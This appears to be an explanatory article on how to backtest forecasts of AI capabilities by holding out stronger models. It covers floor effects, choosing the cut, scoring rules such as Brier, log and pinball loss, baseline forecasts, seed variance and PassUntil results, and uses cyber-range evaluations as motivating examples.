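# Backtesting AI capability forecasts by holding out stronger models

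## Why predictions from near-zero scores need testing

To backtest an AI capability forecast, an analyst fits the forecasting method to weaker or earlier models only, uses it to predict how stronger or later models will score, and compares those predictions with results that are already known. Backtesting matters most for tasks that every available model fails, because scores at or near zero give a forecaster very little to extrapolate from.

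Developers and governments sometimes have to predict whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous that every current model fails at, such as breaking into a well-defended company network. They need the prediction early because some safeguards take months to prepare.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, saw success rates jump from zero on its hardest cyber range. The range is a mock computer network for practising attacks, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range in any attempt, while the same company's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's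 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Success rates had earlier risen from zero on a set of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Two surprising jumps from near-zero scores do not show how often such scores mislead forecasters. Tasks on which the next model also fails get little attention, but a fair count has to include them.

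### Scores at the floor

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ask whether one can predict if the next generation of language models will beat chance on a task where current models do not. They write that forecasters do well on tasks where models have already begun to improve, and they credit OpenAI with forecasts across a thousandfold gap in compute. They knew of no existing method for tasks still at chance, and they proposed one based on fine-tuning, which means training a weak model further on examples of the task.

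The *floor region* is the range of model strength in which scores on a task are zero, or no better than guessing. The score is often a *pass rate*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, which evaluators estimate from repeated attempts. When the task is to write a working program, the floor score is about zero. On APPS, a hard set of programming problems, Snell and colleagues measured pass rates of 0.04% for Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 0.16% for the one with 70 billion. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor score is 25%, and luck makes small differences in ability harder to detect. Over 200 questions, a guesser's score typically differs from 25% by about three percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish a model that knows one answer in fifty from a model that knows none.

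The *emergence point* is the model strength at which performance first rises clearly above the floor. The name comes from work on "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the most common definition of such an ability, from Jason Wei and colleagues: smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. One example is three-digit addition, which a model with 6 billion parameters got right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%. Snell and colleagues locate the emergence point at the bend in a line that is flat up to some model strength and then rises straight. A smooth curve has no such bend, so an analyst who uses one must also define "clearly above", for instance as a pass rate of 5%.

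Two models of the same size may not both gain an ability, even if they are trained the same way. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appears, the models split into a cluster that failed and a cluster that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a single run could make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

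### Measuring model strength

All of these terms need a scale of model strength, and forecasters use several. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Pretraining loss* is a model's average error in predicting text, measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average.

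Loss is arguably the better scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when nobody could predict those capabilities. The rule has exceptions. Berti and colleagues report a study by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two versions of the same Llama 2 model further in languages such as Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same loss in the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests.

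Knowing a model's loss is also not enough to predict its score on a given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks that broke the expected pattern. As models improved, scores on these tasks fell, went up and down, showed no trend, varied erratically, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

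Outsiders often have neither number for the newest commercial models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 selected systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Analysts who want to include these models have to order them by release date or by their scores on other tests.

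Once the models are in order, the analyst can set up a backtest. Suppose six models were trained with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the analyst places the *cut* just above 10²⁴. The four models below the cut form the *fit set*, whose results the forecasting method may use. The two models above it are the *held-out models*, whose results the analyst uses only to score the method. The *forecast distance* is how far a held-out model lies beyond the strongest model in the fit set, here a factor of 10 for one and 100 for the other.

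### A good fit, a backtest and a recorded forecast

Papers and news reports use "predict" for results of very different strength. The weakest is a good fit, where the analyst uses every available score to choose a curve, then measures how close the curve comes to those same scores. A close fit shows that the curve can describe past scores, but a flexible enough curve can do that for almost any set of scores.

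A backtest can show that a forecasting method is wrong because it checks the method's predictions against models whose scores were not used in the fitting. Its weakness is that the analyst usually knows the held-out scores already. An analyst who has seen where scores rose sharply can choose tasks, a metric or a formula that fits those results, even without intending to cheat.

A *recorded forecast* excludes that knowledge, because the forecaster writes the prediction down before a developer trains or releases the model, or at least before anyone tests it on the task in question. The last of these cutoffs is the least strict, because the forecaster may already know a great deal about a released model from other tests.

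*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first backtests several methods on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models. It then uses the method judged best to forecast future scores on three other benchmarks, which test models as agents in software engineering, hacking and AI research. The backtest supports those forecasts only to the extent that the agent benchmarks behave like the leaderboard ones. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is stricter about timing, because each forecast was fixed in a public record before the data existed. But it forecasts a small ability: the formation of induction heads, which are circuits that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text.

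Recorded forecasts take a long time to check, and some can never be checked. Snell and colleagues used the LLaMA 2 results on APPS to forecast that the ability would most likely emerge at about 325 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest LLaMA 2 model. Nobody can check this unless a developer trains a model of that size on the same data. A forecast can also be too vague to score. For example, an expectation that a test will hold "for a lot longer" includes no date or probability.

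### Two curves through the same scores

A good fit to near-zero scores is only weak evidence for a forecast, as an invented example shows. Three models each make 200 attempts at a task. Each model has ten times the training compute of the one before, so we can write their strengths as x = 0, 1 and 2. The two weaker models never succeed, and the strongest succeeds once.

The analyst fits a *sigmoid*, the S-shaped curve that forecasters often use for benchmark scores, flat near zero and flat again near the ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses the same form:

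y = σ(ax + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y is the pass rate, a is the slope and b shifts the curve left or right. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by eᵃ. Ten times the compute multiplies these odds by 2.7 if the slope is 1 and by 55 if it is 4.

Suppose we take one sigmoid with each slope and choose b for each so that both give exactly 0.5% at x = 2, the rate the strongest model achieved.

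| Strength x | Successes in 200 attempts | Pass rate, slope 1 | Pass rate, slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | no model yet | 1.3% | 22% |
| 4 | no model yet | 3.6% | 94% |

The curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points on the three known models, so they would look like the same line on a 0–100% chart. One step beyond those models, their pass rates differ by a factor of about 16. If emergence is defined as a 5% pass rate, it occurs at about 220 times the compute of the strongest known model on the gentle curve and about 4 times on the steep one. For a dangerous task, this might be the difference between having years to prepare and seeing the ability emerge in the next release.

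These scores don't provide enough evidence to choose between the two curves. The usual measure of fit is the likelihood, the probability that a curve gives to the observed results. On the gentle curve, the weakest model has an 87% chance of failing all 200 attempts, the middle model has a 69% chance of doing so, and the strongest has a 37% chance of succeeding exactly once. Multiplying these gives a likelihood of 0.22. On the steep curve, the same three probabilities are almost 100%, 98% and 37%, which gives a likelihood of 0.36. The steep curve therefore makes the results 1.6 times as probable. An analyst who initially considered the curves equally likely would end up giving the steep curve a probability of 62% and the gentle curve 38%.

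The scores are also consistent with slopes outside the range of those two curves. A flat line, on which all three models have a pass rate of 1 in 600 and more compute never helps, has a log-likelihood of −2.10. As the slope grows without limit, the fit keeps improving by tiny amounts and the log-likelihood approaches −1.00. By a common rule of thumb, an analyst needs a gap of about 1.9 to reject the worse of two slopes. The gap between these extremes is only 1.1, so the scores can't reject even the flat line. A program that searches for the best-fitting sigmoid would keep making the slope steeper and forecast near-certain success at x = 3, based on one success in 600 attempts.

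More attempts would help if the task is quick to run. The gentle curve implies that the middle model succeeds about once in 540 attempts, and the steep one about once in 10,900, so a few thousand attempts would probably distinguish them. Evaluators can rarely run that many on a network attack that takes hours. Extra attempts also improve the estimate of the slope only if a sigmoid is the right shape. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by difficulty. As models grew, accuracy on hard questions first fell and later rose, while accuracy on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. For a while these changes cancelled out, so the total score looked flat.

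### What zero successes allow

The example gave the strongest model one success, but often it has none. A score of 0 out of 200 does not establish that the true pass rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a version of this warning, which is standard in medicine. After n operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

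If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule's upper bound of roughly 3/n when n is more than about 30. For n = 200, the bound is 1.5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. If no harmful answer appears in 520 prompts, the true rate may still be 0.57%, or about one in 174. The paper also calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of giving none in a 313-prompt test.

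Long agent tasks are run far fewer times, so the bounds are much looser. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's range. A model that failed all 12 runs could still have a true pass rate of 22%.

Even a success rate of 1.5% may matter, since someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. For forecasting, the greater problem is extrapolating to stronger models. Suppose the strongest model has failed 200 times and its true rate is at the upper bound of 1.5%. A model with ten times the compute would reach 4% if the slope is 1, but 45% if the slope is 4. The 200 failures leave both the starting height of the curve and its slope uncertain, and the two uncertainties multiply.

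The bound also applies only to the model as the evaluators ran it. Better prompts, tools or fine-tuning can raise the same model's pass rate, and no number of failures under the old conditions rules that out.

### What a backtest can add

In the two-curve example, any forecast for x = 3 has to use information beyond the three scores, such as a slope borrowed from similar tasks, a finer measure than pass or fail, or the results of fine-tuning. A forecasting method is in effect a rule for choosing the slope when the scores do not determine it, and testing can show whether the rule gives accurate slopes.

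An analyst can test that on older tasks, because their x = 3 models already exist. The analyst puts the cut at x = 2, lets the method choose a curve, and then checks the curve against the held-out model's result. In 200 attempts, the gentle curve predicts about 3 successes and the steep curve about 43. One held-out model, one step beyond the cut, is therefore enough to distinguish two curves that the three models in the fit set could not.

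One correct prediction is not enough to credit the method, since it could be luck. Tossing a coin to choose between the two curves would give the right answer on all of ten independent tasks about once in a thousand tries. The tasks in a real backtest are seldom independent, because they usually share the same held-out models, and one unusually strong model raises the scores on all of them. Costa makes a similar point about the public record. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 come from one measurement programme, run by the evaluation group METR, so they cannot count as 52 separate confirmations.

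The mix of tasks matters as much as their number. If the analyst picks only tasks on which scores later rose sharply, a method that always predicts a sharp rise will be right every time, but it will raise a false alarm on every task that stays at zero. The backtest therefore has to include tasks on which the held-out models also failed. If a method has correctly separated tasks where scores rose from tasks where they didn't, on many tasks and at the same forecast distance as the current forecast, there is reason to trust its choice between a forecast of 1.3% and one of 22%.

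## How to build and score a backtest

In the six-model example, the analyst only had to draw a line between the fourth model and the fifth. A real backtest involves many more choices, and a careless choice can let held-out scores influence the forecast. A careful analyst works in this order:

1. List the models and tasks. Include every task that meets a stated rule, whether or not later models solved it. Record the number of attempts and the *elicitation* behind each score, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that draw out a model's best performance. Otherwise better tools may look like a stronger model.
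2. Place the cut, and check that every model in the fit set is at the floor.
3. Fit every stage of the method on the fit set alone, including data cleaning and any derived measure of capability.
4. Write down the *specification*, the full set of choices about tasks, metric, curve, cut and data cleaning, and stop changing it.
5. Predict the held-out models' results on every task, and record what a trivial forecast would predict.
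6. Score both sets of predictions.
7. Move the cut back to weaker models and repeat, to see how the error grows with forecast distance.

### Checking the floor and fitting the method

The floor is not always obvious. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems with numerical answers, and Snell and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer from the training problems gets 2.6% right. They fitted their method to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, which are copies saved during training. Results from larger models later indicated that three of these checkpoints were slightly past the emergence point, although all three scored below 3%. The method still made accurate predictions when these three were left out.

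Nobody could have noticed this at the time of the cut, so the rule for what counts as the floor should use only the fit set. For example, the analyst might require that no model in the fit set scores more than two standard errors above the guessing rate. One cut rarely suits every task, and the analyst can leave out tasks on which models in the fit set already score above the floor. Leaving out tasks because the held-out models failed them is cheating, since a real forecaster could not know which tasks those would be.

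Many methods have several stages, and information from the held-out models can leak into any of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score. One such measure is the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The weights depend on which models and benchmarks go into the calculation, so the paper leaves out the benchmark being predicted and, at each cut, uses only the data available by then.

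They also used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They point out that a rating is meaningful only within the pool of models that produced it. Today's rating for an old model partly reflects votes on newer ones, so a strict backtest needs the ratings from the time of the cut.

Data cleaning needs the same care. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) left out some checkpoints with unusually large amounts of training data for their size, which earlier research had identified as abnormal. Such a rule is harmless if the analyst could have applied it without the held-out scores, but it is not harmless to drop a model because it worsens the fit to stronger ones.

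Writing down the specification before computing any held-out error stops the analyst from trying ten curves and reporting the best, but what the analyst already knows about the held-out scores can still influence the specification.

### Cutting by compute, capability or release date

The random split that is usual in machine learning does not work here, because it would put strong models in the fit set and the method would only have to fill gaps between known scores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports a related problem in using a model's past scores to predict its scores on newer questions. The error grew steadily with the age of the scores, a pattern that disappears if the analyst shuffles the dates.

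Holding out the models trained with the most compute tests whether a method can extrapolate to larger training runs. This works best within one family of models, where the developer used the same data and methods. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They knew of no other public family with enough saved checkpoints, a wide enough range of compute and known amounts of training data.

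Compute is a poorer guide to strength when comparing models from different developers. A newer model may outperform an older one trained with more compute, so some models below the cut may already be able to do the task. Pimpale and colleagues' compute figures also leave out training after pretraining and the computation a model uses while answering.

A cut by capability splits models by pretraining loss or by scores on other tests, so the held-out models are stronger, at least by that measure. It also makes data easier to collect. Because models with equal loss tend to perform alike, Snell and colleagues could use checkpoints from one training run in place of separately trained models. But the forecast gives only the loss at which a task will emerge, so a separate prediction is needed for when a model will reach that loss.

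Cutting by release date comes closest to a forecaster's real position, because the fit set contains what was available on a given day. It tests the method against everything that changed afterwards, including new ways of training. But later models are not always stronger, since developers keep releasing small ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cuts by date but, to avoid extrapolation, scores only models within the range of compute that both periods share. This can test whether the relationship between compute and scores is stable over time, but not whether the method works for stronger models.

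A test of forecasts from the floor should hold out models that are both later and stronger than those in the fit set. Pimpale and colleagues come close by scoring their complete methods only on frontier models, which in the tests that use release dates are the models that no earlier model had outscored. That leaves few models, and they warn that the error is likely to be noisier.

### Moving the cut

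With a single cut, one odd result can make a poor method look better than a good one. A remedy from time-series forecasting is to move the cut forward step by step, refit each time and collect the errors (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*).

An *expanding window* keeps all the earlier data in the fit set. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted the second group from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three. A *rolling window* drops the oldest data as new data come in. Zhang and colleagues divided their models into four periods and predicted each from the one just before it. An expanding window uses more data, which helps when there are few models, but a rolling window is better if old models have become a poor guide to new ones.

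To measure the effect of forecast distance, the analyst can keep the target fixed and move the cut back. Schaeffer and colleagues always predicted the same model, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, and varied the compute limit on the fit set. In the six-model example, the analyst would predict the 10²⁶ FLOP model from those up to 10²⁵, then 10²⁴, then 10²³, at distances of 10×, 100× and 1,000×.

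The fit set would shrink from five models to three, so some of the extra error would come from having less data. Fitting to exactly three models each time would remove that difference. The analyst should then report the error separately for each distance, since a forecaster could learn little about any one distance from an average over all three.

### Scoring a predicted pass rate

The most common score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). The analyst squares the difference between each prediction and result, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a method predicts 0% on ten tasks, and the held-out model then scores 0% on nine of them and 30% on the tenth:

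RMSE = √((9 × 0² + 0.3²) / 10) = 0.095

The method in this example missed the one event that mattered, yet its error of 9.5 percentage points may look respectable. Pimpale and colleagues report the same figure, on very different benchmarks, for the method they went on to use. A method that correctly predicted 30% on the tenth task but wrongly predicted 15% on four tasks that stay at zero would also have an RMSE of 0.095.

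Mean absolute error, which averages the differences without squaring them, can be worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that squared error suits a forecast of the mean, while absolute error suits a forecast of the median. If the score on a task has a 10% chance of rising to 30% and otherwise stays at zero, the mean is 3% and the median is 0%. A forecaster minimizing absolute error should therefore predict 0%, however dangerous the task is.

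Logarithms make differences between small pass rates visible. Schaeffer and colleagues use a relative error:

relative error = |log(predicted rate) − log(actual rate)| / |log(actual rate)|

If a method predicts 0.01% and the actual rate is 1%, the relative error is 100%, although the two rates differ by less than one percentage point. The measure also scores overestimates and underestimates differently. In the two-curve example, predicting 1.3% when the actual rate is 22% gives a relative error of 1.9, while predicting 22% when the actual rate is 1.3% gives 0.65. The relative error is undefined when the held-out model never succeeds, because zero has no logarithm. If an analyst drops those tasks, the backtest covers only tasks on which the held-out model succeeded at least once.

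Some methods predict an emergence point instead of a pass rate. Snell and colleagues score these predictions by the difference in pretraining loss between the predicted and actual points, and count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 nats. The "actual" point is also an estimate, which they get by fitting their bent line to all the models, including the held-out ones.

A tenth of a nat can correspond to a large difference in model size. In the LLaMA 2 forecast, about 0.15 nats separated the 70-billion-parameter model from the predicted emergence point at 325 billion parameters. If a task doesn't emerge in any held-out model, its emergence point lies somewhere beyond the strongest one. A prediction of an earlier point is then wrong, but any later prediction could still be right.

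### Scoring the chance of a first success

For a dangerous task, the most useful question is often whether the next model will succeed even once, and a forecaster should answer with a probability. The specification must state the number of attempts. A model with a pass rate of 1.5% has a 95% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, but only 17% in 12.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the usual ways to score such forecasts. Let p be the forecast probability of a success, and let y be 1 if a success occurs and 0 if not. Two standard scores are:

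Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

Both are penalties, so lower is better. Both are also *strictly proper*, which means a forecaster minimises their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. The simple penalty |p − y| is not strictly proper. Someone who believes a success has a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p, which is lowest when they forecast 0%.

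Suppose a forecaster gives every task in the ten-task example a 1% chance of a first success. The log-score penalty is 0.09 for the nine tasks that stay at zero and 4.61 for the tenth, for a total of 4.70. If the forecaster gives each task a 10% chance instead, the penalties are 0.95 and 2.30, for a total of 3.25. The table compares these forecasts with three others.

| Forecast chance of a first success | Brier score, all ten tasks | Log score, all ten tasks | Log score, only the task that rose |
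|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on every task | 1.00 | infinite | infinite |
| 1% on every task | 0.98 | 4.70 | 4.61 |
| 10% on every task | 0.90 | 3.25 | 2.30 |
| 50% on the task that rose, 2% on the others | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 99% on every task | 8.82 | 41.46 | 0.01 |

The 0% forecast gets an infinite log score because it ruled out an event that happened. The Brier score hardly separates 0%, 1% and 10%, so the log score is more useful when the difference between a small chance and none matters. But a single careless 0% can decide the whole comparison. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Before seeing the results, the analyst should therefore choose a score that suits the decision at stake.

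*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that the difference between two forecasts' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened. The gap between 4.70 and 3.25 means that the 10% forecast assigned these results about four times the probability that the 1% forecast did. This is modest evidence, and it depends on one task. If the tenth task had also stayed at zero, the 1% forecast would have scored better, with 0.10 against 1.05.

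Scoring only the tasks on which a success occurred can reward overprediction. In the last column of the table, the best score goes to the forecaster who predicted near-certain success on every task, despite nine false alarms. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In a simulation, they compared an ideal forecast with one shifted upwards by 2.5 units. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the shifted one 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the shifted forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

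*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two weather studies, from 2024 and 2026, that made this mistake by scoring forecasts only when an extreme event occurred. An analyst who cares most about dangerous tasks can give them extra weight, as long as the weights don't depend on the results. The analyst can also safely group tasks by forecast, for example to check how often the model succeeded when the forecast was 20% or more.

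### Scoring a ceiling

A method can also predict a quantile, a level that the result will stay below with a stated probability. A safety team might want a 98% ceiling, the pass rate that the next model has a 2% chance of exceeding. *Pinball loss* is a proper score for such forecasts. If the result y is above the ceiling q, the penalty is 0.98 × (y − q), and if it is below, the penalty is 0.02 × (q − y). The penalty for a ceiling that is too low is therefore 49 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. In the ten-task example, a ceiling of 0% on every task gets a total penalty of 0.294, while a ceiling of 30% gets 0.054.

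*Coverage* is the share of results at or below the ceiling. The 0% ceiling covers nine results out of ten, so its coverage is 90%, below the 98% target. Zhang and colleagues, who also forecast a 98% quantile, report coverage separately for different ranges of compute, because an average pinball loss doesn't show where the errors are or whether the ceiling was too high or too low. These checks need many results, because with ten tasks coverage can only be a multiple of 10%.

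A forecast can have the right coverage and still be poor. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of predicting a 95% range, using 100,000 simulated forecasts for each. All three covered 95% of the outcomes, but on a proper score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, the worst method's penalty was 1.7 times the best one's.

### Baseline forecasts

A forecast's score means little until the analyst compares it with that of a *baseline forecast*, a trivial prediction that the method must beat. The comparison has to use the same tasks and models, because some sets are easier to predict than others. In the floor region, the obvious baseline is that the success rate stays at zero. If most tasks stay at zero, this baseline is hard to beat on RMSE, but a single success gives it an infinite penalty under the log score.

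A fairer baseline for probability forecasts is the base rate, which is the share of tasks that rose from the floor at earlier cuts over the same forecast distance. In the ten-task example, forecasting 10% for each task works well, but only because we know that one task in ten rose. A real forecaster would have to estimate the rate from earlier models.

Analysts often express the comparison as a skill score. For penalties that are zero when the forecast is perfect, the formula is:

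skill = 1 − (method's penalty / baseline's penalty)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With a baseline of 10% on every task, the 1% forecast has a log-score skill of about −0.4, and the forecast that singled out the right task has a skill of 0.73. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For the Brier score, though, the possible gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

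A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues found that repeating last year's score gave about a third less error than averaging all past years, so a method that beats only the average might still be worse than repeating last year's score. Zhang and colleagues compared their sigmoid with a constant that ignores compute. On later models, the sigmoid missed the target coverage by an average of 2.2 percentage points and the constant by 3.6. Without the constant's result, knowing the compute would seem to have helped more than it did.

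### Variants of one base model

Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are fine-tuned variants of the same base models. If a base model cannot do a task, its variants will often fail too, so their results are not independent tests of a forecast.

Suppose the held-out set contains 200 models, with 20 variants of each of 10 base models, and the forecast errors for two variants of the same base have a correlation of 0.8. The number of independent models that would give an equally precise average error is:

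200 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 12

To estimate the uncertainty of a backtest's result, the analyst should therefore resample whole base models rather than single variants.

A release-date cut can also put variants of the same base model on both sides. A model released after the cut may be a light revision of one in the fit set, which makes its score easy to predict. The analyst can avoid this by keeping all variants of a base model on the same side, or can at least report held-out models that have a variant in the fit set separately from those that don't. Zhang and colleagues report a set of later models separately in this way, distinguishing those built on base models already in their data from those in new families.

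### Luck in a single training run

Even an unrelated held-out model is a noisy target, because its training involved chance. Developers start training from random numbers and usually present the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the *seed*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to count or add, and some succeeded while others of the same size failed, although only the seed differed. With one seed, counting accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the models grew, while with another it jumped suddenly. A forecaster who saw only one of these series could misjudge how the ability emerges.

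The team found a similar split in a language model. They took the open model Qwen2.5-0.5B and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, and did this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of models scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other cluster scored 25% or more. With a version three times as large, all 80 models scored around the guessing rate of 25% or above.

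The models still split into clusters on a finer measure, their loss on the MMLU answers, but their training losses were spread smoothly around a single peak. Models with similar training loss can therefore differ in whether they have gained an ability, so defining the cut by that loss does not remove this source of noise.

This limits what one held-out model can show. Suppose that 60% of training runs at its size would produce a model that can do the task. The ideal forecast is 60%, which has a log loss of 0.51 if the developer's one run succeeds and 0.92 if it fails. Its expected loss is 0.67, only slightly below the 0.69 for a forecaster who always says 50%. The analyst would need about 400 independent results for the expected gap between the two forecasters to reach two standard errors.

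Nobody knows how much the largest commercial models vary in this way, because training one many times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues used small models and partial resets for the same reason. A backtest can reduce the noise by including held-out models from several training runs near the emergence point. Extra checkpoints from one run help much less, because they share a seed.

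## Tests within one model family, using many attempts per task

Several teams have run backtests on series of models that one developer trained in the same way, so the models differ mainly in scale. The teams also have each model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task may succeed seven times in 10,000, and a forecaster can extrapolate from that 0.07% success rate.

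### OpenAI's coding forecast

Much of this work follows OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks with automatic tests. The forecasts came from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and they used a power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = A / Cᵇ

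Here C is training compute, and A and b are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models.

The law averages the logarithms of success rates, so an improvement on a hard problem counts as much as the same proportional improvement on an easy one. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 0.01%. The ordinary average is 25%, and the hard problem barely affects it. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.7%. The drawback is that zero has no finite logarithm, so a single problem that a model never solves makes its average meaningless.

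OpenAI avoided this by fitting the law only to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of samples. It also dropped the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the forecast. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

The thousandfold forecast distance is much longer than that of most later tests. But OpenAI made the forecast for problems that its small models sometimes solved, so the result isn't evidence about problems they never solved.

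### Sampling until the model succeeds

OpenAI did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the exercise. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first open attempt at something similar. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r are correct. If that takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Harder questions therefore get more samples.

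In practice they set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 samples, or 10,000 on HumanEval, so the estimate for a single question is rough. With r = 2 and a small true rate, r/K is on average about twice the true rate, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. A question with no success in 100,000 samples gets a score of zero, although its true rate could be as high as 0.003%.

To extrapolate these rates, they derived a law for pass rates from the known law for loss. As a model's number of parameters N grows, its loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) falls roughly as:

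loss = cN⁻ᵃ + L₀

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is. The derivation then has three steps:

1. A loss of L nats on a token means that the model gives the correct token a probability of e⁻ᴸ.
2. The chance of producing a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so the losses on its tokens add up.
3. If a strong enough model could always answer correctly, L₀ is zero for every token. If the loss also falls at the same speed a on every token, the sum has the same form as the loss on one token.

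The result is:

pass rate = exp(−cN⁻ᵃ)

where c is now the sum over all tokens in the answer. The derivation also assumes that one way of writing the answer is far more likely than all the others. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line that a forecaster can extend:

log(−log pass rate) = log c − a log N

Performance that follows a smooth law of this kind can appear to jump suddenly. Suppose a is 0.3 and a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many parameters would then have pass rates of 0.3%, 5.5% and 23%. In a test with 100 attempts, the small model would almost certainly score zero, and the model 10 times its size would score zero 73% of the time.

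### How well PassUntil predicted a larger model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code alone and one on both code and text. Each series had seven models, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and they predicted the largest model's results from those of the other six. They fitted one curve to the average pass rate on a test, and also tried fitting a separate curve to each problem and averaging the predictions.

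Fitting a separate curve to each problem makes sense because pass rates change with model size differently across problems. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8% of the time. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, the team predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relationship between loss and pass rate on easier problems.

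| Test and training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast, one curve per test | Forecast, one curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
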